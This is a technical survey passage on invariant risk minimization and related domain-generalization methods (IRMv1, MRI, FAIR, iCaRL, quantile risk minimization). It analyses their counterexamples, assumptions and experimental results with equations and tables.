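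## Does the IRMv1 penalty detect invariance?

The predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed is invariant except on inputs that almost never occur in training. A more basic problem is that the IRMv1 penalty can be exactly zero for a predictor that uses an environmental feature on every input, even with unlimited data that cover the whole input space. Kamath and colleagues found such a predictor with only two binary inputs.

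With squared loss, full IRM, which allows any function as the classifier, requires that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X^e) - Y^e \mid f(X^e) = h\right] = 0$$

for every output $h$ that occurs in environment $e$. Whenever the model outputs 0.8, for example, the labels must average 0.8 in every environment. The scalar test behind IRMv1 requires only that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(X^e) - Y^e\right) f(X^e)\right] = 0.$$

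The IRMv1 penalty is zero when a single equation holds in each environment. The equation requires the error times the output to average to zero over all the inputs, so an error at one output can cancel an error at another.

### A counterexample with two bits

This example again uses the reduced form of Colored MNIST, where shape, colour and label are each $+1$ or $-1$. Kamath and colleagues lower the label noise from 25% to 10%, so shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Below, "scalar IRM" means the predictor with the lowest training loss among those that pass the scalar test exactly. The loss is half the mean squared error.

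| | ERM | Full IRM | Scalar IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for shape $+1$, colour $+1$ | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Output for shape $+1$, colour $-1$ | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss, colour disagrees 20% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss, colour disagrees 25% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss, colour disagrees 90% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

For shape $-1$, reversing the signs of both inputs reverses the sign of the output. Kamath and colleagues report a loss of 0.28 for ERM in the last row, but the predictor they give has a loss of 0.30 there (0.28 is its loss at 80% disagreement). With either figure, scalar IRM relies more on colour than ERM does and has a higher loss when colour becomes misleading.

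It passes the test because the contributions of two errors cancel exactly in each environment. When shape and colour are both $+1$, the labels average 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second, so an output of 0.956 is slightly too high in both. When shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$, the labels average 0.385 and 0.5, so an output of 0.294 is much too low. The second error is larger, but it has less weight in the sum because that case is rarer and has a smaller output.

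All three predictors' outputs have the same sign as the shape, so all three classify 90% of the examples correctly in every environment. The damage is to their confidence, which matters to anyone who uses the outputs as probabilities, but comparing accuracies would not reveal it.

### Why the extra solutions exist

Léon Bottou, a co-author of the original IRM paper, supplied a short derivation. Write the predictor as $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_1$ is shape and $x_2$ is colour. Let $a$ be the correlation between shape and label, which is 0.8 here, and $b$ the correlation between colour and label, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. The scalar test becomes

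$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab\,w_1 w_2 = a w_1 + b w_2.$$

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves $w_2(2a w_1 - 1) = 0$. If $w_2 = 0$, then $w_1$ is either 0 or $a$, which gives the two predictors that are truly invariant. Otherwise $w_1 = 1/(2a)$. Substituting this value makes the terms with $b$ cancel, and

$$w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

With $a = 0.8$, the weights are 0.625 on shape and $\pm 0.331$ on colour. The positive colour weight gives the scalar IRM predictor in the table.

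These extra solutions exist only if $a^2 > 1/2$, which means label noise below about 14.6% or above about 85.4%. The original Colored MNIST, the best-known test of the method, has 25% label noise, so it could not have revealed this problem. On its two-bit version, scalar IRM and full IRM choose the same predictor. With logistic loss, a similar failure occurs when the label noise is below about 7.7%.

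### More environments and a stronger penalty

Because $b$ cancels, the extra solutions pass the test for any rate of colour disagreement. Kamath and colleagues prove, for general predictors on the two bits, that any two different environments with the same label noise determine which predictors pass, so adding more environments with that label noise does not rule out any more predictors.

Adding environments can still change which of the passing predictors has the lowest training loss. The scalar IRM predictor has a lower loss than the invariant one whenever colour disagrees with the label less than about 29% of the time on average across the training environments. A hundred environments with rates between 1% and 28% would therefore give the same result as two. An environment with reversed colours could help by raising the average above 29%, but only if someone had already collected data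 in which the misleading correlation does not hold.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRMv1 to text classification. It states that IRM relies on spurious correlations varying between the training environments, and it builds its environments so that they do. Spurious correlations also vary in the two-bit model, but the scalar test fails there, so variation alone is not enough to make the test work.

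When the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM and puts a weight of 0.25 on colour. As $\lambda$ grows, this weight rises smoothly towards 0.33. A user who strengthens the penalty in response to poor results in a new environment would therefore make the problem worse by increasing the reliance on colour.

The choice of loss can weaken even full IRM. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that, for a classifier, IRM's constraint may require the environments to agree only on where the probability of a positive label crosses one half, which happens when the risk is the error rate. In the example above, following shape is the best decision for all four inputs in both training environments, so a representation that keeps colour satisfies the constraint.

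### The same test with neural networks

Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with images, training small networks on Colored MNIST with 10% label noise. They ran each method 100 times with random settings and squared loss. ERM and IRMv1 had about the same loss in the test environment. For each method, the network with the lowest training objective did about as well there as always predicting zero.

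IRMv1 lost the advantage it had on the original problem, but it did not do worse than ERM, although the exact solutions suggest it would. Training on a finite sample need not reach the exact minimum, and a network that sees coloured pixels has to separate shape from colour first. The failure of IRMv1 became clearer when Kamath and colleagues gave the network separate branches for shape and colour, and was clearest when they also swapped the roles of the two, so that colour was the invariant feature. It was generally less clear with logistic loss. The experiments are good evidence that the penalty can fail to help, but weaker evidence that it does harm in practice.

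The IRMv1 penalty can vanish when a classifier fits its training data perfectly. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that, even when the fit is imperfect, the squared gradient in each environment is at most $2L$ times the total training loss, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change for the given representation.

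### When two predictors are both invariant

Even if full IRM replaced the scalar test and the training environments correctly identified every invariant predictor, training could still choose the wrong one, because an invariant predictor can have different risks in different environments.

Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments indexed by a number $\theta$ between $-1/6$ and $1/3$. Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each take the value $-1$, 0 or $+1$. The first takes each value with probability $1/3$. The second is 0 with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$ and otherwise $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. In every environment, the average label is $0.3x_1$ given the first input alone and $0.3x_2$ given the second alone, so both are invariant predictors. No predictor that uses both inputs is invariant, because the relation between the label and the pair changes with $\theta$.

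The rule based on $x_1$ has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the rule based on $x_2$ has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM prefers the $x_2$ rule because its loss is lower (0.461 at $\theta = -0.1$). But as $\theta$ approaches $1/3$, the input $x_2$ is almost always 0 and provides no information about the label, so the rule's loss approaches 0.5, the same as for always predicting zero.

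The difference of 0.03 is small and the family is artificial, but the same thing could happen with any invariant feature that becomes uninformative in a new environment, such as an animal's markings in photographs taken at night. Testing the whole distribution of the label given the features would not help, because here that is also the same across environments. Requiring the features and the label to have the same *joint* distribution everywhere would select $x_1$, but no representation can meet that requirement when label frequencies differ across environments.

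### Finite samples

The analysis so far assumes that the learner knows each environment's distribution exactly. In a finite sample, correlations differ slightly from their true values, so a relation that is identical in three environments looks slightly different in each. Usually, then, no useful predictor is exactly invariant in the sample.

Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments that share a label noise of 25% and have colour disagreement of 10%, 20% and 30%. With the exact distributions, full and scalar IRM both find the rule based on shape. To imitate the sampling error typical of about 7,500 examples per environment, they change the label noise to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and shift the colour rates by similar amounts. Scalar IRM then finds only the predictor that always outputs zero.

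The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single coefficient $\beta$. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) shows that the IRMv1 penalty for such a model is exactly

$$\lambda \cdot \text{average over } e \text{ of } \left(q_e \beta^2 - c_e \beta\right)^2,$$

where $c_e/q_e$ is the best coefficient in environment $e$. Each term is zero if $\beta$ is the best coefficient for that environment or if $\beta$ is zero. For a rule that uses only shape, the best coefficients in the three altered environments are 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498. No single value matches all three, which leaves only zero.

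Such small mismatches matter little when the penalty weight is moderate. Among rules that use only shape, always predicting zero has the lower IRMv1 objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 7,400. That threshold is well within the range of penalty weights searched in the original Colored MNIST experiments, which ran from 100 to a million. Kamath and colleagues find that IRMv1 behaves almost the same on the exact and altered environments for small $\lambda$, but as $\lambda$ grows it switches abruptly to the zero predictor on the altered ones.

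Increasing $\lambda$ slowly enough as the sample grows might avoid the collapse, but the result would approach scalar IRM, which allows solutions that full IRM rules out. Kamath and colleagues suggest relaxing full IRM instead, so that the classifier only has to be close to optimal in each environment. They leave open how to train a model this way.

### Matching outputs given the label

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, propose a different condition. They start by rewriting the scalar test as

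$$\mathbb{E}[f(X^e)\,Y^e] = \mathbb{E}[f(X^e)^2].$$

The right-hand side depends on the environment, so both sides can change together. For the scalar IRM predictor in the two-bit model, both sides equal 0.70 in the first environment and 0.67 in the second. Full IRM requires the average label given the output to be the same function of the output in every environment.

In a simple problem with predictors of the form $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, adding one condition to the scalar test, $\mathbb{E}[(f - Y)f^3] = 0$, would eliminate both extra solutions. Huh and Baidya therefore go too far in concluding that restricting the classifier leaves IRM with no meaningful form of invariance, even if the restricted class contains several nonlinear functions. However, a network with many possible outputs may need many more conditions.

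Their alternative is called MRI, for "mirror reflected IRM". IRM compares the average label among inputs with the same output. MRI compares the average output among inputs with the same label, and requires

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X^e) \mid Y^e = y]$$

to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that $\mathbb{E}[f(X^e)\,Y^e]$ be the same. In the two-bit model this quantity is $aw_1 + bw_2$. Since $b$ differs between the environments, $w_2$ must be zero, and minimising the training loss then gives $w_1 = 0.8$, the right answer.

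The same argument gives a guarantee for linear models. Let $z_c$ be the invariant features and $z_e$ the $d_e$ environmental ones, with weights $w_c$ and $w_e$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[fY] = w_c^\top \mathbb{E}[z_c Y] + w_e^\top \mathbb{E}[z_e Y].$$

If $\mathbb{E}[z_c Y]$ is the same in every environment, each environment after the first adds one linear equation that $w_e$ must satisfy. With more than $d_e$ environments in general position, the only solution is $w_e = 0$. Rosenfeld and colleagues derived the same number of environments for IRM in their Gaussian model, but MRI-v1 doesn't need normally distributed features or binary labels. The constraint is also linear in the weights, so every local minimum is global. In a regression example with one feature of each kind, gradient descent on MRI-v1 always reached the invariant predictor, while most IRMv1 runs ended elsewhere, depending on the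 initial weights.

There is no such proof for nonlinear models, and the predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed would nearly satisfy MRI's condition too.

### Results on images

Huh and Baidya tested MRI-v1 on three synthetic image problems. In the first, each image combines a coarse wave pattern with a fine one. The direction of the coarse pattern is the invariant feature, while the fine pattern's link to the label disappears in the test environment. The second problem is the original Colored MNIST. The third is a variant of it with 10% label noise, in which colour agrees with the label 100% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

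They trained each method in two ways: with an ordinary penalty, and with an augmented Lagrangian. The latter adds a term that accumulates any remaining violation of the constraint during training, so the penalty weight can stay moderate. These are the cross-entropy risks and accuracies in the test environment:

| Method | Wave patterns | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
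| ERM | 1.16, 50% | 1.44, 10% | 0.73, 80% |
| IRMv1, penalty | 0.69, 52% | 0.69, 23% | 0.69, 52% |
| IRMv1, Lagrangian | 0.51, 77% | 0.69, 66% | 0.47, 91% |
| MRI-v1, penalty | 0.46, 85% | 0.66, 63% | 0.40, 86% |
| MRI-v1, Lagrangian | 0.47, 86% | 0.64, 65% | 0.29, 90% |
| ERM, misleading link removed from training data | 0.47, 86% | 0.58, 74% | 0.24, 94% |

A model that always gives each class a probability of one half has a risk of 0.69. With the ordinary penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to this constant prediction. The Lagrangian method greatly raised its accuracy, so some of IRMv1's poor results come from the training method rather than the scalar test itself.

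In the last column, the Lagrangian versions of IRMv1 and MRI-v1 have almost the same accuracy. But the risk of IRMv1 rises from 0.17 in training to 0.47 in testing, while that of MRI-v1 rises only from 0.25 to 0.29. As in the two-bit model, a dependence on colour is visible in the risk but not in the accuracy. On the original Colored MNIST, MRI-v1 has a risk of 0.64, only slightly better than the constant answer.

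The advantage did not carry over to photographs. Huh and Baidya tested the methods on two-class problems from VLCS, which combines several photo collections, and from the camera-trap images of Beery and colleagues. MRI-v1 reached test accuracies of 71% and 36%, compared with 75% and 39% for ERM, although its test risk was lower on both. On the camera-trap problem, every method did worse than chance. Huh and Baidya attribute this to a lack of overlap between the environments; both IRM and MRI need such overlap. The networks and images were small, so these results are weak evidence about what larger models could do.

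### Where MRI's condition is wrong

MRI suits problems in which the label causes the invariant features. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) describes a model that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. The lighting differs between clinics, but the disease damages blood vessels in the same way everywhere. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the visible damage should therefore have the same distribution at every clinic.

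The condition usually fails when the features cause the label. In the weather-station example, the average altitude of stations with a given temperature differs between countries, so MRI would treat altitude as an unstable feature.

In the three-variable model, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, the averages of $X_1Y$ and $X_2Y$ are $s$ and $2s$. For a linear rule, MRI-v1 therefore requires $(w_1 + 2w_2)s$ to be the same for $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, which means $w_1 = -2w_2$. The output of any such rule is uncorrelated with the label, so the best choice is to predict zero everywhere. This gives a total squared error of 60, compared with 30 for the causal rule that IRM finds.

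Neither condition is right when a changing common cause links the label to an unwanted feature. In Wang and Veitch's example of cheerful product reviews and "helpful" votes, this link may be stronger for some kinds of product than for others. The parts of the text that do not depend on the writer's mood then have the same distribution for every kind of product, but their relation to the label can change, whether we predict the label from them or them from the label. The right approach here is to match the distribution of the features themselves, which would discard altitude in the weather example.

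Wang and Veitch prove that only these three causal structures are possible if environments differ only in the distribution of a hidden common cause of the label and the unwanted features. The user has to know which structure applies before choosing a penalty.

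## Which extra assumptions restore a guarantee for nonlinear models?

Nonlinear models create two difficulties for invariance methods. A few environments cannot rule out every wrong representation, and the training data do not show how a representation behaves on inputs outside that data. Several groups have proved guarantees under assumptions that remove one or both difficulties. How useful these guarantees are depends largely on whether a user can tell that the assumptions hold.

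### Environments that vary smoothly

Kamath and colleagues study environments described by a parameter $\theta$, such as the rate at which colour disagrees with the label. In their example, a link stays constant across the training range and then weakens, so continuous dependence on $\theta$ is not enough for a guarantee. Extra smoothness is not enough either. A link that stays constant up to $\theta = 1/4$ and then falls in proportion to $e^{-1/(\theta - 1/4)}$ has derivatives of every order, but nothing in the training range shows that it will fall.

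The positive result assumes that the probability of each combination of input and label is an *analytic* function of $\theta$, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. An analytic function that is constant on one interval is constant everywhere, so if the average label given the features is the same throughout an interval of training environments, it is the same in all environments.

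When there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two training environments are enough for full IRM. This is because a representation can group the inputs in only finitely many ways, and if it is not invariant, the average label given one of its features is a non-constant analytic function of $\theta$, which takes the same value in two environments only by coincidence. For example, if the average label among pictures with grass is $\theta(1-\theta)$, the environments $\theta = 0.3$ and $\theta = 0.7$ both give 0.21, but two values of $\theta$ drawn at random almost surely give different averages.

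The scalar test behind IRMv1 has infinitely many candidate predictors, because a predictor can output any number, so the proof requires a set of training environments with positive measure, such as an interval of $\theta$. Full IRM requires the same when the inputs can take infinitely many values.

The assumption also implies that any picture possible in one environment must have some chance of occurring in almost every training environment, because a non-zero analytic function is zero at almost no value of $\theta$. For example, cows in snow may be extremely rare in the training countries, but not impossible. New inputs are therefore not a problem for someone who knows the exact distributions, but they are still a problem for someone with a finite sample.

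No dataset can show that a function is analytic rather than merely smooth. Assuming analyticity may also help little in practice, even when the assumption is correct. Suppose the strength of a link is $0.8/(1 + e^{100(\theta - 1/2)})$, which is analytic. For $\theta$ below 1/4 it stays within about $10^{-11}$ of 0.8, but at $\theta = 0.6$ it is almost zero. Two training environments with $\theta$ below 1/4 reveal the change in theory, but no realistic sample would be large enough to detect it.

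### Counting parameters

Arjovsky's doctoral thesis contains another result that needs only two environments. It assumes a hidden cause with finitely many values, a binary label with random errors, and a binary effect that copies the label with an error rate that depends on the environment. The input can be any invertible function of the cause and the effect, however nonlinear. According to the theorem, for almost every pair of error rates, any representation that satisfies full IRM's constraint must ignore the effect, and the one with the lowest training error recovers the cause. Arjovsky describes Colored MNIST as a special case.

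The theorem's statement omits one exception. If the two shapes are equally common, the feature "shape and colour agree" depends on colour but is independent of the label, so it satisfies the constraint. The exception is harmless because the best prediction from that feature is a constant.

For more general problems, Arjovsky derives a guarantee by counting equations. Suppose the class of possible representations has $q$ parameters and each representation outputs $k$ features. Requiring a fixed linear classifier to be optimal gives $k$ equations per environment. Arjovsky proves that more than $q/k$ environments identify the invariant representation if they are in *nonlinear general position*. With a million parameters and 100 features, that means more than 10,000 environments.

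Nonlinear general position has two parts. First, the equations must be independent at every representation in the class, which makes their solutions isolated points. Second, whenever there are more equations than unknowns and the solutions are isolated, there must be at most one solution. The theorem also assumes that the correct representation belongs to the class and solves the equations, so it is the only solution. The general position assumption therefore already contains most of the theorem's conclusion. Unlike the linear version, it has not been proved to hold almost always, so Arjovsky calls the theorem mostly illustrative.

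The theorem also requires every representation in the class to be smooth and to respond to $k$ independent directions at every input. This excludes the predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed, which ignores the environmental features near the training data. But it also excludes many ordinary ReLU networks, whose output can be constant over whole regions. A larger class of representations is more likely to contain the correct one, but it needs more environments.

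A linear last layer in the representation can also prevent solutions from being isolated. Suppose the correct representation is $(\phi_1, \phi_2)$ and the classifier is $(1, 0)$. The same classifier is optimal on $(\phi_1, \phi_2 + a\phi_1)$ for any number $a$. If the class contains all these representations, as it does when the last layer can be any linear map, the solutions form a line.

### Polynomial models and sample size

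Ahuja and colleagues, in their comparison of ERM and IRM, assume a polynomial equation for the label. The hidden causes reach the inputs through a linear mixture, so only the label's equation is nonlinear. The label is a linear function of the causes and their products, so an adapted version of the linear proof applies when these are all treated as features. With 20 causes and degree 3, there are $20 + 400 + 8{,}000 = 8{,}420$ features, counting repeated products. Because there are so many features, the theorem needs on the order of $n^p$ environments for $n$ inputs and degree $p$.

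Unlike the original theorem for IRM, this analysis covers finite samples. It replaces the exact constraint with a limit $\varepsilon$ on the average squared gradient. The table below gives sufficient numbers of examples, where $M$ is the number of candidate predictors, $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure, and $\nu$ the permitted excess risk. $L$ bounds the loss, and $L'$ bounds its derivative with respect to the scalar classifier.

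| Type of shift | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2M}{\delta}$ | the larger of $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4M}{\delta}$ and $\frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$ |
| Hidden common causes or effects of the label | no number is enough | $\frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2M}{\delta}$ |

Under covariate shift, the term with $\varepsilon$ does not depend on $M$, so the other term determines the sample size when the set of candidates is large enough. With $M = e^{1000}$ and $\delta = 5\%$, IRM needs only 0.07% more examples than ERM.

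With hidden common causes or effects of the label, IRM finds a rescaled copy of the invariant rule, with a scale factor that differs from 1 by order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Halving that difference requires dividing $\varepsilon$ by four, and therefore 16 times as many examples. For a finite set of candidates, the required sample grows like $n^2$ in the linear case and $n^{2p}$ in the polynomial case, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $p$ is the degree. With 20 inputs and degree 3, that is 64 million examples instead of 400, ignoring constants.

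In the linear version, the proof assumes that no candidate predictor is close to zero. This excludes a real problem, because the zero predictor always passes the scalar test and IRMv1 can collapse to it in practice. A user can count the environments and can tell from a poor fit that the polynomial's degree is too low, but a good fit within the training range does not show that the same polynomial applies beyond it.

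Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on two environments from the variant of Colored MNIST with a hidden common cause. IRM's test error was 45%, which was lower than ERM's roughly 70% but only slightly better than guessing.

### Selecting columns with an adversary

If the causes are columns of a table, the label can be almost any function of them, because the columns have only finitely many subsets. Nonlinear ICP also works in this setting, but it often fails to find the parents.

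Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, propose an alternative called FAIR (focused adversarial invariance regularisation). They assume that some unknown set of columns $S^*$ predicts the average label through the same function $m^*$ in every environment. Only the average has to be stable, so the label can be noisier in some environments than in others. FAIR trains a predictor $g$ against one adversary $f^e$ per environment:

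$$\min_g \max_{\{f^e\}} \sum_e \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(Y^e, g(X^e))\right] + \gamma \sum_e \mathbb{E}\left[(Y^e - g(X^e))\,f^e(X^e) - \tfrac{1}{2} f^e(X^e)^2\right].$$

Each adversary predicts the errors of $g$ using only the columns that $g$ uses. Its best prediction is the average error given those columns, so the penalty in each environment equals half the mean squared difference between $g$ and the best prediction of the target from the same columns. The penalties are all zero only if $g$ is optimal in every environment, which is full IRM's constraint. If each adversary could use only multiples of $g$, the result would be IRMv1's penalty up to scaling, and errors at different outputs could cancel again.

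When the loss is half the squared error and the functions are unrestricted, the risk for a given set of columns equals the unavoidable noise plus the unweighted penalty. The best $g$ for those columns is therefore always the pooled regression on them, and the weight $\gamma$ affects only the choice of columns.

In the two-bit model with 10% label noise, on which the scalar test failed, the regression on shape and colour has a total loss of 0.311 and a penalty of $0.00098\gamma$ over the two training environments. The regression on shape alone has a loss of 0.36 and no penalty. FAIR therefore drops colour for any $\gamma$ above about 50.

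Gu and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough. With neural networks as $g$ and $f^e$, the error in estimating $m^*$ shrinks at the same rate as if one already knew $S^*$ and regressed the label on only those columns. This holds however complicated the misleading relations are. The rate also improves automatically if $m^*$ is built from functions of only a few variables each. The main condition is that whenever including some columns would bias the pooled regression, their relation to the label differs between environments.

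The variables that FAIR selects need not be the causal parents. The earlier ICP example used the chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ and three environments. Given environments A and C, which differ in the noise of $X_2$, ICP returned nothing, but FAIR with a large enough $\gamma$ selects $X_1$. Given A and B, which differ only in the variance of $X_1$, FAIR selects both variables, because the pair has a stable relation to the label and predicts it better than $X_1$ alone. Gu and colleagues call the selected variables "pragmatic direct causes" and show that they match the true direct causes when the interventions are varied enough.

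A user can partly check the assumptions. If every set of columns has a large penalty, no suitable $S^*$ exists. But a small penalty does not prove that a set is unbiased, since the environments may not vary in a way that would reveal the bias.

The statistical guarantee applies to the minimum of the objective, which training may not find. To avoid searching every subset of columns, Gu and colleagues give each column a random on–off switch that training gradually pushes towards always on or always off, and they alternate gradient steps for the predictor and the adversaries. Simulations and real data support this procedure, but the hardness theorem described earlier makes it unlikely that any fast procedure succeeds on every problem.

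### Recovering hidden variables

With photographs, a method has to recover the hidden variables before it can select among them, and passive data alone do not determine them. Suppose shape and background are independent standard normal variables. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables with the same joint distribution, each of which mixes shape and background. A camera that undid the rotation before forming the image would produce the same pictures, so no amount of passive data can identify the true pair. The rotation angle could also vary with distance from the origin, which gives infinitely many nonlinear alternatives.

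Side information can exclude some alternative representations. If shape has a variance of 4 in another environment and background still has a variance of 1, the rotated variables have a covariance of 1.5 there. Someone who knew that the hidden variables were independent in every environment could therefore reject the rotation. Brehmer and colleagues used a different kind of side information, pairs of samples from before and after an intervention.

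Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the label and the environment of each training example. Their method, iCaRL (invariant causal representation learning), assumes that hidden variables generate the input in the same way everywhere, that different hidden values give different inputs apart from noise, and that the label depends on its hidden causes in the same way in every environment. It also assumes that, given the label and the environment, the hidden variables follow an exponential-family distribution. Apart from a fixed factor and a normalising constant, the logarithm of the density is then

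$$\sum_j \lambda_j(y, e)\, T_j(z),$$

where $z$ are the hidden variables and only the weights $\lambda_j$ depend on the label $y$ and environment $e$. Some of the functions $T_j$ involve a single variable. The others are outputs of a ReLU network, which allow the variables to depend on one another.

iCaRL has three phases:

1. Fit a generative model that recovers the hidden variables.
2. Test which of them cause the label.
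3. Train a predictor on those causes. For a new input, search for the hidden values most likely to have produced it.

Lu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the first phase recovers the hidden variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each. The number of combinations of label and environment must exceed the number of functions $T_j$, and the weights must vary in enough independent ways. Each hidden variable needs at least two functions. Ten variables and one network output therefore require at least 21 functions and 22 combinations, or at least 11 environments if the label is binary.

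This guarantee may be fragile. If the variances of the hidden variables change between environments, the rotated variables depend on each other through a product term. A ReLU network cannot reproduce that term exactly but can approximate it arbitrarily closely. A model with the wrong variables can therefore fit a finite sample almost as well as the right one, unless something limits the size of the network.

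The second phase relies on the idea that two variables become more dependent, once the label is known, only if both cause it. For example, if altitude and cloud both lower the temperature, then among equally cold stations the lower ones tend to be cloudier. But an effect of the label can behave in the same way. Let

$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y - 0.9X_1 + N_2,$$

where $X_1$ and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. The correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.07, but given $Y$ it is −0.54. The test would therefore classify $X_2$ as a cause, although this model meets the paper's conditions on the causal graph.

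From the three phases, Lu and colleagues conclude that iCaRL has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk. Their argument relies on the assumed density being positive for every value of the hidden variables, so no new environment can contain a combination that was impossible in training. As with analytic families, this assumption removes the problem of new inputs.

Lu and colleagues tested iCaRL on data in which the label equals $X_1$ and a random neural network turns $X_1$ and its noisy copy $X_2$ into ten inputs. The noise in $X_2$ had a scale of 0.2 and 2 in training and 100 in the test. The mean squared test error was 221 for ERM, 150 for IRM and 28 for iCaRL. Always predicting zero would have given an error of about 1, because the label has variance 1 in every environment, though Lu and colleagues present iCaRL's result as a clear gain. When the inputs were a linear mix of $X_1$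 and $X_2$, iCaRL had a test error of 1.01, while ERM and IRM had almost none. The experiment shows that iCaRL reduces the damage from a changing feature, but not that it finds a useful predictor.

### Guarantees for most environments

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, make their main assumption about how environments arise. Training and test environments are random draws from one distribution $\mathbb{Q}$, as if a researcher had picked hospitals at random from a national list. Quantile risk minimisation (QRM) then solves

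$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{e \sim \mathbb{Q}}\left(R^e(f) \le t\right) \ge \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, it minimises the risk level that a predictor does not exceed in 90% of environments. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ minimises the median risk, and $\alpha = 1$ minimises the worst-case risk, ignoring environments of probability zero.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of examples in each grow. The result doesn't depend on the kind of shift, but it needs many environments. With five training environments, a predictor chosen in advance has a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that all its training risks lie below the true 90% quantile. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 29 environments, and more if one uses the same environments to choose among many predictors.

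This guarantee is not stated in terms of causes, but it connects to causal prediction as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The practical algorithm, EQRM, smooths the training risks into a distribution whose tail extends beyond the largest of them. As a rough illustration, suppose this distribution is normal. In Colored MNIST, a rule based on colour has error rates of 20% and 10%, with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 5%, while a rule based on shape has an error rate of 25% in both environments. When $\alpha$ is above about 97.7%, the estimated quantile for colour is more than two standard deviations above the mean, so it exceeds 25% and EQRM would prefer shape.

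Eastwood and colleagues prove that, in the limit, EQRM learns a predictor with equal risks across the training environments, and they give conditions under which this predictor is the causal one. Such conditions are needed because, as with V-REx, equal risks are the wrong goal when the label is noisier in some environments than in others.

A flexible model can also equalise its risks artificially. Suppose the pictures in each environment carry a different logo, so a network can tell the environments apart. The network could follow colour in both but reverse its answer on one in eight pictures from the second, raising its error rate there from 10% to the first environment's 20%. Its risks would then be equal, and lower than the shape rule's, but it would fail when the colours reversed. A user who measures equal risks therefore cannot tell from them whether the predictor is causal.

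### Assumptions and checks

| Result | Main assumption | Guarantee | Can a user check the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues, analytic families | Probabilities are analytic in the environment's parameter | With finitely many inputs and labels, almost any two environments identify the predictors that are invariant everywhere | No |
| Arjovsky, discrete cause | Finitely many causal values, a binary label and effect, invertible mixing | Two environments are almost always enough for full IRM | Mainly in synthetic data |
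| Arjovsky, general position | Independent equations with at most one solution | More than $q/k$ environments identify the invariant representation | No, and many ordinary networks violate it |
| Ahuja and colleagues, polynomials | Polynomial label equation, linear mixing, of order $n^p$ varied environments | IRM comes close to the invariant rule with finite data | Partly: the number of environments, and the fit within the training range |
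| Gu and colleagues, FAIR | A set of columns with a stable average label, and environments that expose misleading columns | Same error rate as if the columns were known, with as few as two environments | Partly: large penalties for every set would refute it |
| Lu and colleagues, iCaRL | Exponential-family hidden variables and a fixed generating process | Recovery of the hidden variables with unlimited data | No, because the variables are hidden |
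| Eastwood and colleagues, QRM | Environments are random draws from one distribution | Bounded risk in a chosen share of new environments, given many training environments | Yes, if the user draws the environments at random |
| Eastwood and colleagues, EQRM as $\alpha \to 1$ | Equal risks single out the causal predictor | Recovery of the causal predictor | Only whether the training risks are equal |

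## Do invariance penalties help trained deep networks?

The guarantees so far apply to exact solutions, or to samples large enough to approximate them. A deep network has a limited training set and often enough parameters to fit every example in it, including the mislabelled ones. If it does, its training loss is close to zero in every environment, and so is the invariance penalty.

### Memorised labels hide the violation

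Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that a network with zero training loss in every environment satisfies IRM's constraint, whatever features it uses. This is because no other classifier could do better on those features in any of the environments. The IRMv1 penalty is zero as well, because a smooth loss that cannot be negative has a zero gradient wherever it equals zero. V-REx's penalty is also zero, because the risks are all equal. Adding environments doesn't help as long as the network can fit them too. This result requires only a network large enough to fit the training data, whereas the counterexample of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires a representation that switches its behaviour at the edge of that data.

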